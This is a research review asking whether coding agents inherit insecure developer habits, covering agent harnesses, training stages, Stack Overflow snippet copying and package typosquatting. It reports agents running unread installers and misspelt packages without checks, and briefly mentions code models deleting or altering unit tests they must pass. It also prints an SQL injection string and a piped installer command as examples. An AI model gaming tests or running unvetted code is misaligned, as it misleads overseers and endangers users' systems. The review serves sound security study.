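# Do coding agents inherit insecure developer habits from their training data?

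## What a coding agent is, and what inheriting a habit would mean

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, run commands, install software and edit code. Programmers give agents bugs to fix and projects to set up, and often leave them to work unwatched. The model learned much of what it can do from text and code that people wrote, and people who write software paste in code they have not read and install packages without checking them. Unvetted code is code that someone uses or runs before anyone has checked its content, source or known flaws. Agents also run unvetted code, and it is natural to suspect that they learned to do so from people.

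Some recent papers treat inherited insecurity as fact. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) states that a model trained on public human code "reproduces the insecurity of that corpus". *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of the field, calls code models "insecure by default" for the same reason. The remedy depends on whether they are right about the cause. If the carelessness is in the model's weights, developers have to change the training, but if it comes from the software around the model, adding a check there may be enough.

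### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. To act, it needs a harness, a program that passes it the task, runs its commands and may require approval for an action or block it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line agent. The harness first assembles a prompt containing general instructions, a list of the tools the model may call, and a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, followed by the user's request. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, such as a request to print the file `README.md`. The harness carries out the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This cycle can run to hundreds of tool calls before the model returns a final answer and control goes back to the user.

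Every file the agent opens therefore becomes part of the text from which the model predicts its next command. In Bolin's example, the README begins with an installation command, `npm i -g @openai/codex`, which then remains in the same prompt as the user's request.

The harness could also intervene after the model proposes a command and before the command runs. Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, examined four harnesses at this point. Claude Code shows the user each command and waits for approval. Copilot CLI, Codex CLI and Cursor's agent run commands immediately if the user starts them with the options that waive approval. None of the four looked a package up in its registry, compared its version with a list of known vulnerabilities or checked where the download came from. Only the model or a person watching could make these checks.

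### Pretraining, midtraining and post-training

In pretraining, developers show the model the start of a document (a book, a forum thread, a source file) and adjust its parameters so that it predicts the continuation better. This objective has no term for safety, so if most programs omit a certain check at a certain point, the best prediction is to omit it. Post-training then turns this predictor into an assistant. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how developers do this by giving the model dialogues between a user and an assistant and reinforcing the responses they prefer.

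In post-training for code, developers may fine-tune the model on chosen examples, train it on pairs of better and worse answers, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task and training uses its score to adjust its later behaviour. The survey of code models describes scores based on whether the program compiles and passes its unit tests. Some training schemes also subtract points for flaws found by static analysis, which inspects code automatically without running it.

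Many current coding models go through a stage between these two, called midtraining, which complicates the idea of inheritance. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) describes the recipe NVIDIA used for two of its models. According to the paper, pretraining text usually contains almost no records of agents at work. The midtraining blend is about 41% pull requests (proposed code changes, with the discussion around them where it exists) and 20% whole repositories. A further 10% consists of agent traces, which were produced by models. These are logs of over a million runs by earlier agents, containing some 30 million tool calls.

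Most of the gain came from that tenth of the data. In a trial on the smaller model, midtraining without traces raised the score after later fine-tuning from 59.7% to 60.5% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real bugs. Midtraining with traces raised it to 63.5%. The test measures skill rather than caution, but the result suggests that a model may learn a good deal of its behavior as an agent from other agents. If an agent learned from such traces to run installers without reading them, it learned the habit from a model. That model may have learned it from people, which would make the inheritance second-hand, or its own post-training may have produced it.

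### Flawed code and unsafe conduct

Discussions of insecure agents often conflate two problems that differ in how they do harm and how they could enter a training corpus. The first is a flaw in the code an agent writes. For example, a program might look up a user by joining strings: `"SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"`. If a visitor enters `' OR '1'='1` as a name, the condition becomes true for every row, and the database returns the whole table. The standard remedy is a parameterised query, which sends the name separately so that the database never reads it as part of the command.

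The other is unsafe conduct by the agent while it works. Kozak, Zilouchian Moghaddam and Sivaraman (2025), in *When Developer Aid Becomes Security Debt*, logged agents on 93 software-setup tasks and sorted their insecure steps by CWE, the public catalogue of types of software weakness. These steps included typing passwords into command lines, disabling identity checks on remote connections, leaving files that any user could overwrite, and running downloaded scripts without checking their integrity (CWE-494).

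A flawed query harms nobody until the program runs where an attacker can reach it, and a reviewer may catch it first. A script that an agent downloads and runs takes effect at once, with the permissions of whoever launched the agent, and may leave nothing in the project for a reviewer to see. The two also differ in how they enter the training data. Public repositories contain flawed code, so models train on it directly, but developers' conduct appears only where someone wrote it down, in a tutorial, a README or a build script. Evidence that models inherit flaws in code is therefore weak evidence that they inherit conduct.

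Both kinds can come from habit or from ignorance. An insecure habit here means a recurring unsafe choice made when a safer one is available and, often, known to the one choosing. Models do seem to have much of the relevant knowledge. *SoK* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2026) turned 456 published secure-coding rules into 6,382 questions, and four models averaged between 86% and 97%. One of them, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, wrote working and secure code in only 60.5% of function-sized tasks and 34.2% of web-application tasks. Those two figures overstate the gap between knowledge and practice, because they count broken programs as failures. Among programs that worked, 71.3% in the function-sized tasks and 65.0% in the web-application tasks withstood the attacks. Ignorance also remains a plausible cause, since across ten models, those with higher scores on the questions tended to write more secure code.

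*Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026) tested recognition more directly by asking models to review their own flawed code. The models identified 70 of 89 flaws that a mathematical solver had proved real, though models in the main study had produced vulnerable code in 55.8% of cases. The two figures are only loosely comparable because they come from different sets of prompts and partly different models, mostly small or old ones. The review also included only flawed code, so it did not measure how often the same models would have flagged sound code. Blain and Noiseux founded the company whose analysis tool counted the flaws.

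A third line of evidence comes from inside the model. Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026), in *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, collected matched secure and insecure snippets, recorded the model's internal activations on each set and subtracted one average from the other:

v = mean(secure) − mean(insecure)

The result is a direction, v, in the model's internal space that tracks security. Comparing v with the activations during code generation showed that models were often "aware" of a flaw while writing it, meaning only that their activations distinguished secure from insecure code. Adding a multiple of v to the activations moved the output towards secure code, so the signal has some effect on what the model writes.

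Bagmar and Saraf reproduce a single case that illustrates conduct, a session in which Claude Opus 4.8 installed `tdqm`, a misspelling of the popular package `tqdm`. When asked whether it had verified the package, the model listed the checks it had skipped, starting with looking at the package's registry entry. However, the question strongly suggested the answer, the user had typed the misspelt name, and the package turned out to be harmless.

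Given these results, many of the failures are unlikely to be due to simple ignorance, but the results do not show where the habit came from. Blain and Noiseux suspect the training data because they believe C code on the internet overwhelmingly lacks the overflow check their models left out. They did not count how often the check is missing.

### One command, five explanations

Suppose a user asks an agent to set up a project, and the setup guide contains a command of the form `curl <address> | sh`. The first half downloads a script, and the vertical bar passes it straight to the shell, which executes it before anyone has read it. The agent runs the command as written, although it could have saved the script, read it and compared it with a published checksum first. Kozak and colleagues logged commands of this form for the installers of uv, which manages Python packages, and RVM, which manages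 versions of Ruby.

The pattern may be common in the training data. If installation pages and build scripts repeat it often enough, the model will give it a high probability whenever a tool needs installing, and the agent will tend to produce it even when no guide suggests it. This is the inheritance hypothesis, and it is the only one of the five explanations that requires the agent to have learned its insecure habit from human examples in its training data.

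The guide was also in the prompt, and an agent that follows instructions will follow these, whatever its training data contained. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) records Claude 4.5 Opus scrolling through a README and then running the dependency installer named there without ever opening the installer file. Here the agent imitates from context, copying a pattern from the files it is reading rather than one stored in its weights. A person probably wrote the guide, so a human habit may well be involved, but a more careful guide would have led the agent to act more carefully.

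Reinforcement learning could also produce an insecure habit. When the score depends on finishing the task, reading a script before running it takes extra steps and does not raise the score. A model that initially tended to read scripts first could lose that tendency over many rounds of training without ever seeing a careless human. This is an inference from how such rewards work, not a finding about installers. It is plausible because rewards do teach models behavior that nobody intended. The survey of code models describes models that delete or alter the unit tests they are supposed to pass. The selection of training data can have a similar effect. The filters that Singhal and colleagues list for their agent traces remove unfinished runs and repetitive inspection of files, but not unsafe commands.

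A harness that runs commands without checking or asking explains why the command ran, while the other explanations concern why the model proposed it. These causes overlap somewhat, because the harness also supplies the instructions at the start of the prompt, which can affect what the model proposes. Bagmar and Saraf found that the same model could catch an attack in one harness and install it in another.

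Finally, the risk may be acceptable. Kozak and colleagues ran their agents in a container, an isolated environment that the user can throw away. When they reviewed the insecure steps their automatic detector had missed, most were ambiguous because they would be insecure on a live system but arguably fine in a test environment. If the piped installer is a similar case, there is no insecure habit to explain, and a competent engineer might have done the same. But this explanation holds only if the agent would act differently on a laptop full of passwords, which we cannot tell from a run inside a container.

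Several of these causes can be present at once. An agent might have learned the pattern in training, seen it again in the guide, and be running under a harness that blocks nothing. Removing any one cause could then leave the behaviour unchanged. Separating them takes experiments that vary one cause at a time.

### The case for inheritance, and the reply

The simplest argument for inheritance is that a model trained to predict human code will, if it predicts well, also predict common mistakes. One such mistake, an unsafe way of handling file paths, turned up in over 1,700 projects, according to the survey of code models. Marks and colleagues argue more generally that a model learns in pretraining to simulate many kinds of people and characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. The assistant can then show human traits that nobody asked for, as when Claude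 refers to "our ancestors" in explaining why people crave sugar. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this account is, and it does not necessarily predict carelessness. If post-training selects something like a conscientious expert, the agent should inherit the expert's habits rather than the average programmer's.

Text is an incomplete record because people tend to leave out what they assume the reader already knows. Linguists call the result reporting bias, and *Understanding Natural Language Understanding Systems. A Critical Analysis* (2023) traces it to the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim that speakers should be as informative as necessary and no more. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) compared the colours that text assigns to objects with the colours people assign to them, and on most measures found a worse match for objects with a single typical colour, where naming the colour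 adds the least information.

Programmers seem to leave out the checks they make before running a command in the same way. A tutorial gives the command but seldom mentions that its author glanced at the web address, recognised the project or opened the script the first time. *daVinci-Dev* (2026), a study of how to train coding agents, makes a similar point about pull requests. The commit history shows which files changed, but not how the developer found them, what they read before editing or how test results shaped the next attempt. If this is right, a model could end up less careful than the people it learned from, because its training data includes their commands but not their checks. However, this argument relies on research into other questions. The linguistic work concerns colours and everyday knowledge, *daVinci-Dev* concerns skill at fixing bugs, and neither measured how often programmers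 check silently or how often they write it down.

However, the corpus also holds security guides, code reviews and incident reports, which are written to spell out such checks. *RedSage* (2026) ran a topic classifier over FineWeb, a large collection of web text, and labelled about 0.77% of it as cybersecurity. That is some 90 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), although the classifier did not measure how much of the text describes checking anything. The pull-request data that Singhal and colleagues used also includes review discussions. Reporting bias can even favour caution, since writers over-report rare and newsworthy events, as *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) points out. For example, people write articles about a poisoned package but not about the thousands of uneventful installations that day. The same paper notes that models overcome reporting bias to some extent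 but still reflect the biases of their corpus.

Both positions are hypotheses about which part of the training data governs behaviour. Patir and colleagues found that models score highly on secure-coding questions, which suggests that models absorb security writing. Someone who believes agents inherit insecure habits can accept this but argue that such writing shapes what a model produces when the topic is security, whereas an agent halfway through a setup task is continuing a text that looks like a setup guide.

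## Studies of developers who copy code from the web

Agents could have inherited a habit of using unvetted code only if developers had that habit and left evidence of it in what they wrote. Most of the research on this concerns Stack Overflow, a site where programmers post questions, other programmers answer with short pieces of code called snippets, and readers vote the posts up or down. *An Empirical Study of C++ Vulnerabilities in Crowd-Sourced Code Examples* (Verdi, Sami and colleagues, 2019) cites a survey of 122 of the site's users, 79% of whom had copied code from it within the past month. About half copied without crediting the post.

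A programmer may read and test a snippet before using it, so copying is not necessarily careless. Researchers have therefore looked for copies of snippets with known flaws, which a careful reader should have rejected or fixed.

### Insecure snippets in published software

*Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues, 2017) reports the largest search, which covered 1.3 million free Android apps from Google Play. The researchers first went through Android discussions on Stack Overflow and extracted every snippet that called a security library, which gave them 3,834 distinct snippets. Reviewers labelled 1,360 of these by hand as secure or insecure. A classifier trained on those labels then sorted all 3,834 and marked 1,161, about 30%, as insecure. In testing, the classifier agreed with the reviewers about nine times in ten.

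Google Play distributes apps in compiled form, so the researchers could not simply compare text. They converted snippets and apps into a common representation and drew a program dependency graph for each method, recording which instructions use the results of which others. Renaming a variable or reordering unrelated lines leaves this graph almost unchanged. To compare two graphs, they counted the instructions of each type and the links between them, and calculated

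J(X, Y) = Σ min(Xᵢ, Yᵢ) / Σ max(Xᵢ, Yᵢ)

where Xᵢ and Yᵢ are the counts for feature i in the snippet and in the app. Identical counts give 1, and the threshold for a match was 0.91. Because short snippets can share a graph by accident, the app also had to contain all of the snippet's constants and the names of the security methods it called.

By this measure, 15.4% of the apps contained a security-related snippet from Stack Overflow, and 15.0% (196,403 apps) contained an insecure one. Most of these apps (180,388) contained the same insecure snippet. When an app opens an encrypted connection, a component called a trust manager checks that the server's certificate is genuine. The snippet replaces this component with one whose methods are empty, so the app accepts any certificate and an attacker on the network can pose as the server. The other insecure snippets together appeared in 43,941 apps,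 or 3.4%.

The larger figure is weak evidence of copying. Empty methods have no dependency graph, so Fischer and colleagues had to match them by name, and Java fixes the names. A developer who switched off the check without visiting Stack Overflow would have matched too. The direction of copying is also uncertain. Nearly all the apps with insecure connection code matched a snippet from a question, but only about one in eight matched a snippet from an answer. People asking for help often paste in code they already have, so they may have copied some of this code from their apps to the site. The researchers accept that the apps and the site could both have got the code from a third source, but they think this unlikely, partly because the insecure snippets found in the most apps also had more views than those found in the fewest.

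Where the code came from matters less for the question of inheritance. Some 180,000 apps shipped with the empty certificate check, whether developers copied it, wrote it themselves or got it from a library. Only 441 apps contained one of the secure snippets for the same purpose. For hash functions, which turn data into a fixed-length fingerprint, the pattern was reversed, with 4,012 apps containing a secure snippet and 14 an insecure one. Developers' carelessness thus seems to depend heavily on the task. Switching off the certificate check makes an error message go away, whereas choosing an outdated hash function saves almost no effort.

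Verdi and colleagues used a more direct sign of copying. Programmers sometimes leave a link to a Stack Overflow answer beside the code they took from it, and a public data set lists the GitHub files that contain such links. The linked answers yielded 72,483 C++ snippets, of which 2,056 remained after the removal of exact duplicates. Reviewers spent 868 hours on these and judged 99 vulnerable, or just under 5%.

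The paper's abstract states that 2,859 GitHub projects reused the 99 snippets, but the body gives that figure as the number of links from GitHub to the 69 answers containing them. A file may link to an answer without including its flawed code. A search of the linked files for characteristic fragments of the snippets found 287 matches. Inspection showed that developers had corrected the flaw in 34 of these files and left it in 253. Verdi and colleagues regard their count as a lower bound, which is reasonable because many people copy code without leaving a link.

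Their definition of a vulnerability was broad. The most common label was "bad coding practices", which covered signs of careless work that are not necessarily exploitable, and the reviewers' initial agreement was only modest. One of the clearer cases is a function for generating random strings, from an accepted answer with more than 174,000 views. It picks each character with `rand() % sizeof(alphanum)`. The size includes the invisible end marker of the character list, so the function occasionally puts that marker in the middle of its output. It also never seeds the random number generator, which makes the string predictable.

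The researchers reported 174 flaws to the affected projects and received 15 replies. Nobody disputed the findings, but eight developers kept the code, arguing that it would never be exposed online, and only two had fixed it. The replies are too few to show what developers in general think, but they do show that some insecure code stays in place because its owner has considered the risk and accepted it. Clone detection (the automatic search for copied code) cannot distinguish this from neglect.

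### Votes, acceptance and reputation

A developer who cannot judge a Stack Overflow snippet might reasonably rely on the answer's votes, the reputation score of the user who posted it, or whether the asker marked it as "accepted". In *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, Chen, Fischer and colleagues (2019) tested whether these signals pointed readers to secure code. They collected Java snippets that appeared on the site at least twice, labelled them by hand, and ended up with 785 secure answers and 644 insecure ones.

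Votes did not help readers identify secure answers. Insecure answers had an average score of 14 and secure ones an average of 5, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.97). The test compares how the answers rank rather than their averages, so a few very popular insecure answers probably explain the gap. Acceptance did not help either, since 45% of accepted answers were insecure, the same share as in the whole sample. Answers by "trusted users", those with at least 20,000 points, were somewhat safer, with 34% insecure. Among all answers about encrypted connections, 70% were insecure.

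These figures describe duplicated snippets and may not hold for the site as a whole. However, readers view duplicated snippets more often than others, so these are the ones a developer is most likely to see.

In The Register's *Java security plagued by crappy docs, complex APIs, bad advice* (2017), Josh Heyer, who managed Stack Overflow's community team, urged programmers to read the full answer, the alternatives and any warnings in the comments before using a solution. The apps that Fischer and colleagues studied suggest that many did not. Snippets with a security warning in the comments appeared in more apps than those without one, and the empty trust manager was among those with warnings. Popular posts attract both critics and copiers, so this does not mean that warnings encourage copying. Insecure answers also often had no warning. Chen and colleagues found 32 near-identical answers that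 disabled certificate checks, and in 25 of them neither the answer nor the comments mentioned the danger.

### Experiments with developers

Studies of finished code cannot show what the programmers knew or what they would have done with better sources. Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) describe an experiment on the second question, first published in 2016 as *You Get Where You're Looking for*. They gave 54 people, mostly students, four tasks in a partly built Android app, with 20 to 30 minutes for each. One task was to make an encrypted connection work with a server whose certificate had the wrong name. Participants could do this carefully by writing an exception for that one certificate, or carelessly by accepting every certificate, as the empty trust manager does. The instructions did not mention security.

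The researchers assigned participants to one of four groups, which differed only in the sources they could consult.

| Permitted sources | Working solutions | Secure solutions among these |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow only | 35 | 18 (51%) |
| Any website, plus two books | 29 | 19 (66%) |
| Two books only | 37 | 27 (73%) |
| Official Android documentation only | 21 | 18 (86%) |

Among working solutions, those from the documentation and book groups were significantly more likely to be secure than those from the Stack Overflow group. But the Stack Overflow and documentation groups, which were about the same size, each produced 18 solutions that both worked and were secure. The Stack Overflow group also produced 17 that worked but were insecure, while the documentation group produced 3. Stack Overflow may have given working code to people who would otherwise have failed, rather than leading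 many people away from a secure solution they would have found without it. Several participants in the documentation and book groups could explain the secure approach correctly but could not turn it into working code.

Participants who could use any website began every attempt with a Google search and visited the official documentation more than any other source, but as time ran out they often pasted a snippet from Stack Overflow. Their results resembled those of the Stack Overflow group. Experience made little difference to security. The 14 professionals completed slightly more tasks than the other participants, but about two thirds of the working solutions were secure among professionals and non-professionals alike.

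In *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*, Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues (2017) asked 20 computer science students to write the registration code for a social network. The students had up to a full day and could use anything on the internet. Ten were told to store users' passwords securely. The other ten were not told this and believed the study was about the usability of programming frameworks.

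Secure storage means that a thief who steals the database cannot easily recover the passwords. The program adds a random value, called a salt, to each password so that two users with the same password get different results. It then runs the combination through a deliberately slow one-way function, called a hash. The researchers scored each solution out of 7 and counted 6 or more as secure. All ten students who had not been asked for security scored 0. Of the ten who had been asked, four scored 6, three scored between 1 and 5.5, and three scored 0.

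Half of each group worked with Spring, a framework with a built-in function for storing passwords securely. Three of the five Spring users who had been asked for security used the function. None of the five who had not been asked used it, so its availability made no difference to them.

With ten students in each group, the study cannot reliably estimate how often developers fail, and it was designed mainly to learn how they reason. Still, seven students in one group tried to protect the passwords and none in the other did, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance. One objection is that students in a laboratory have no real users to protect. *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021), a later study of password storage, summarises follow-up experiments that partly answer this objection. Freelance developers also ignored security unless prompted, and developers who believed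 they were coding for a company seldom stored passwords securely without being asked.

### Which findings have held

Users can edit posts on Stack Overflow, so a finding about its snippets may go out of date. In *Stack Overflow Meets Replication*, Jallow and Bugiel (2025) repeated six studies with newer copies of the site's data, and four produced significantly different results. The two whose findings still held both concern the misuse of Java's security libraries, and one of them is the study by Fischer and colleagues. Jallow and Bugiel suggest that few people on the site have the expertise to notice and fix such errors. They studied how the site's code changes, so their results do not show how many current apps contain that code.

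The results that changed moved in different directions. In a study of Python, the share of questions with at least one insecure answer fell from 18.1% to 4.9%. In a study of C and C++, the number of snippets with detected weaknesses rose from 11,748 to 30,254, while the number of snippets long enough to examine grew by less than a third. Jallow and Bugiel used a newer version of the analysis tool, which may account for part of the increase. The original C and C++ study had concluded that editing tends to make snippets safer, since 41.8% of the flawed snippets edited three or more times had improved. In the replication, the figure was 7.4%, and four fifths of the flawed snippets had never been edited.

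User reputation still did not distinguish secure Python answers from insecure ones. A study of C, C++ and Android code found almost the same share of insecure posts among accepted answers as among the rest, and the replication found the same. The replication's result is weak evidence, because only 11% of the posts the detection tool marked as insecure in the newer data were actually insecure.

Jallow and Bugiel did not repeat the studies by Verdi and colleagues, Chen and colleagues or Acar and colleagues, so the exact percentages in those studies are best read as describing the site in the 2010s. Posts from that period still matter for language models, because correcting a post does not correct copies already made from it. Researchers have traced one insecure file-server snippet from the web to chatbots' answers.

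### Ignorance, popularity and unstated requirements

Developers clearly copy code often, but how often they do so without checking it is much less certain. Clone detection finds flawed snippets that reached a finished program, but it misses those that a developer read and rejected, or repaired so thoroughly that the copy no longer matched. None of these studies therefore gives the proportion of copied snippets that developers vet, which a direct comparison with agents would need.

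Part of the problem is that developers don't know the code is insecure. The most widespread insecure encryption snippet in the Android study, found in 18,000 apps, uses a weak mode called ECB. Java selects ECB by default when a programmer asks for the AES cipher and specifies nothing else, so many developers may have used it without knowing. Developers' knowledge also goes out of date. Answers recommending MD5, a broken hash function, peaked in 2014, two years after attackers publicly exploited its weakness. In *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen*, developers who stored passwords insecurely thought they were following best practice.

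Yet some developers knew better. One of Acar and colleagues' participants said "I know this is a very bad idea" and used the snippet anyway. Naiakshina and colleagues asked only some of their 20 students for secure code. One student who was not asked rated their own knowledge of password storage at 7 out of 7 and scored 0, while the student with the lowest self-rated security expertise was asked and scored 6. In a pilot study, some participants had the skill to add secure storage but did not think the task called for it. They went back and added it when they reached a questionnaire about secure storage after finishing the task.

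There is weaker evidence that developers trust whatever is popular, because none of these experiments changed an answer's votes while keeping its content the same. Some participants' remarks suggest that they do. One participant in Acar and colleagues' experiment was reassured by how many people on Stack Overflow had the same problem. A student in the password study chose a hash function because forums recommended it and it had many votes, and it was a good choice.

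The best-supported cause is that developers are not told security is required, since their behaviour changed when Naiakshina and colleagues changed the request. Acar and colleagues did not ask any group for security, and they found a similar lack of attention to it. Participants said nothing about security while working on 79% of the tasks, and only four ever used "secure" or "security" in a search. But the groups still differed, so the code that developers find also affects what they write.

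An agent that leaves out security when the prompt does not mention it would behave much like these developers. That alone would not show that it had learned to do so from them, because any person or agent that treats the request as the complete specification will leave out the same things.

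## Studies of developers who install and run code they have not read

Developers can see the code they paste from Stack Overflow, but when they install a package they usually see only its name. Some installers also let the package run its own code before anyone has had a chance to read it.

### How installation runs code

The command `pip install requests` makes pip, Python's standard installer, download the `requests` package from PyPI, the public registry for Python, and put it where programs can load it. Some packages need preparation first, such as compiling, so they can include a script to do this. When pip installs a package from its source archive, it runs a file called `setup.py`, which can contain any Python code. npm, the main package manager for JavaScript, also runs scripts that packages supply. Microsoft describes an attack in which one of these scripts downloaded a second program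 from the attacker's server, saved it in a temporary folder and started it as a separate process during an ordinary `npm install`.

Installation scripts have the same permissions as the user who runs the install command. Saccone, in *npm hydra worm disclosure*, therefore considers installing a package no safer than piping a downloaded script into the shell, although he thinks most developers see installation as less risky.

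Some other package managers give developers more time to read a package before its code runs. According to *what other package managers are vulnerable to typosquatting* (2016), a blog post by Nikolai Tschacher, PHP's Packagist stores a package in a folder without running it, and Rust's Cargo runs a package's build script only when the developer builds the project. The package's code still runs once a program loads it, so the delay helps only developers who read the code first.

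A single command also tends to install many packages besides the one it names. *Software Supply Chain Smells* (2026) cites an estimate that installing an average npm package means trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers.

| Check | What the developer does | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Compares the spelling with the project's own page | A plausible new name, or a hijacked release of the real package |
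| Source | Confirms that the download comes from the expected registry | A malicious package in that registry |
| Version | Looks the version up in a list of known vulnerabilities | Anything nobody has reported yet |
| Signature or provenance | Verifies who published the release, or which build process produced it | An attacker who controls that build process |
| Content | Reads the code | Flaws the reader misses, or a binary that differs from the published source |

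Checking a package's name is quick but catches only a minority of attacks. The security company Sonatype examined 4,309 malicious packages and found that only 9% relied on misspelling, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Move Past Typosquatting to Realistic Package Impersonation*. The rest had names that sounded like plausible plugins or helpers. Checking the name also fails when an attacker compromises a genuine package. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes how an attacker took over the account of the lead maintainer of axios, a widely used JavaScript package, and in March 2026 published two malicious versions of it in the correct registry.

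Missing provenance can reveal such a release, but only if earlier releases of the same package had it. Santos-Grueiro found earlier evidence of this kind for 17.5% of the attacked npm packages counted. Reading the code would catch more, but some packages do not link to their source, and a prebuilt package may not match its published source.

### Tschacher's experiment with misspelt names

Tschacher tested the simplest of these checks for his bachelor's thesis at the University of Hamburg. He uploaded harmless packages to PyPI, npm and RubyGems (the Ruby registry) under 214 names that developers might type by mistake, such as `reqeusts` for `requests`. He generated 166 of the names by listing possible typos of two package names and chose the rest by guessing how people misspell, according to Help Net Security's *How programmers can be tricked into running bad code*. During installation, each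 package ran a small program that sent basic facts about the computer to a university server and warned the user that they had probably installed the wrong package.

Tschacher's typosquatting experiment ran from early November 2015 to late January 2016, in two phases that lasted roughly two months in all, according to Edge's *Typosquatting in package repositories* (2016). The server received 45,334 messages. Nuclear Monster's *Typosquatting Package Managers* (2016) quotes Tschacher's explanation that these came from 17,289 distinct internet addresses and that pip ran `setup.py` twice for each installation. The number of addresses is therefore a better measure than the number of messages, although several people can share an address and one person can use several. Bagmar and Saraf incorrectly cite the result as 45,334 installations in two weeks.

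PyPI accounted for 15,221 of the addresses, RubyGems for 1,631 and npm for 525. Edge reports that 43% of those who installed a package did so with administrator rights, while Help Net Security puts the share at about half. Those rights would have given a malicious package control of the whole machine.

Tschacher's program also searched the command history on Linux and other Unix machines for wrong package names that people had tried, and he registered some of these for the second phase. Some of the errors were misunderstandings rather than typos. The names could include ones like `urllib2`, which a developer who types `pip install urllib2` has spelt correctly without realising that it is part of Python and needs no installation.

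Very few people visited the web page linked in the warning. Help Net Security infers that most never noticed anything wrong, but they may instead have read the warning, corrected the command and had no reason to follow the link.

The experiment showed that the attack works, but it did not measure how often developers make the mistake, because Tschacher did not know how many typed the names correctly. A later test allows a rough estimate for one name. In *typosquatting nltk on pypi*, Partridge registered `ntlk`, a misspelling of the language-processing package `nltk`, and recorded 28,839 installations from 10,938 addresses in about seven months. The real package had about two million downloads a week at the time, or some 60 million over the same period, which is roughly 2,000 for every mistaken installation. Most of those downloads came from automated systems that read the name from a file,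 so the error rate among people typing it must have been higher. On Stack Overflow, Partridge had found 244 occurrences of `ntlk` and 21,228 of `nltk`, a ratio of just over 1%.

Partridge works in security and started the project after typing `ntlk` three times in a row during a demonstration. Expertise does not prevent typos like this. The insecure habit is installing a package without first looking at its registry page, where a typo would be easier to see. Bagmar and Saraf suggest that developers have so far been protected by the moment before they press enter, when they may notice a strange name. Developers may well catch most errors this way, but they did not catch these.

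Mistyped package names also end up in files that models train on and agents read. Bagmar and Saraf found the misspelling `tdqm` in over 960 `requirements.txt` files, which list the packages a Python project needs. Their search included duplicated projects, so fewer people than that made the error. Training data that included these files would also contain the correct name, `tqdm`, far more often.

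### Choosing packages by reputation

When developers choose a package deliberately, they mostly judge it by signs of its popularity. For *What are the characteristics of highly-selected packages?*, Mujahid, Abdalkareem and Shihab (2022) asked 118 JavaScript developers to rate 17 factors from 1 (not important) to 5 (very important). Documentation came first with an average of 4.64, followed by downloads (4.30), GitHub stars (3.97) and having no vulnerable dependencies (3.70). The presence of tests averaged 3.14.

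Reading the source code was not among the 17 factors, so its absence from the results proves little. However, 30 respondents answered an open question about anything else they considered, and the researchers found no new factor in their answers. The researchers also compared 2,527 packages and found that those that many others depended on had more downloads and stars. The link with downloads is partly circular, because installing a package also downloads the packages it needs.

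In *Trusting code in the wild*, Hamer, Imtiaz and colleagues (2024) surveyed 285 contributors to widely used Rust packages, about 14% of those they invited. Only 24% said they always or often reviewed changes to a dependency's code before adding or updating it. That figure probably overstates how many read the code closely, since 44 respondents said they only skimmed the changes, for example by reading the changelog. Others said that reviewing everything was too hard, that the project did not matter enough, or that they trusted the Rust community and its tools to catch problems. That trust may be misplaced, since Hamer and colleagues cite earlier research in which only 11% of package updates had all their code reviewed before release.

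About half the respondents (51%) said that a contributor's reputation always or often affected how carefully they reviewed a change. The researchers then showed each person ten names from the Rust community and asked how closely they would review that contributor's code. Of the 241 who answered for all ten, 61% gave the same answer every time. Some had misread the question as being about their own projects, where they reviewed everything, but the result still suggests that reputation matters less in practice than people say. Respondents had also never heard of the person named in 41% of the cases where project records showed that the two had worked together.

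*Dependency Update Strategies and Package Characteristics* (2023) summarises earlier studies of JavaScript and other developers, which also found that people relied on popularity, active maintenance and similar signs. All these surveys are based on self-reports, and none measured how often people actually opened a package before installing it. The respondents mostly maintain packages, so they are likely to be more careful than the average developer.

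### Updates and signatures

A package that was safe when a developer chose it can become unsafe when someone discovers a flaw, so developers need to recheck the version periodically. For *Understanding npm Developers' Practices, Challenges, and Recommendations for Secure Package Development*, Peruma, Choy and colleagues (2026) invited 1,000 npm package developers to take a survey and received 75 usable responses. When asked how often they updated their dependencies or audited them for vulnerabilities, 15 respondents said monthly, the most common answer, and 14 said never. The question combined updating and auditing, so the answers can't be separated into a rate for each, and it did not cover how long a known flaw stays in place.

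Eight of the 75 reported using no security tools, so at least six of the 14 who answered "never" had a tool that could warn them. False alarms may explain some of this, since 35 respondents complained of them, and one called 99% of npm's reported vulnerabilities "idiotic". The most common obstacle was lack of time, which 49 mentioned. The developers ranked supply-chain attacks as the greatest of eight threats and misspelt package names as joint last.

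A signature is cryptographic evidence that a file came from the holder of a particular key and has not changed since. Companies seem to value signatures more on their own products than on other people's. *An Industry Interview Study of Software Signing for Supply Chain Security* (2024) reports on interviews with 18 practitioners. All said that their organisations signed finished software, but only three reported any verification of signatures on outside dependencies. Most of the others said that open-source packages rarely had signatures, and that knowing who signed a package was no reason to trust it.

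The complaint about missing signatures was fair for a long time. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) cites a 2016 finding that about 4% of PyPI projects listed a signature, and a 2023 report that many PyPI signatures were unusable because the public key was missing. The situation has since improved. Santos-Grueiro found that 43% of sampled npm packages and 40% of sampled PyPI packages had at least one release with provenance, a signed record of the automated build that produced the release. The samples favour packages with frequent releases, so the shares across all packages in each registry may be lower.

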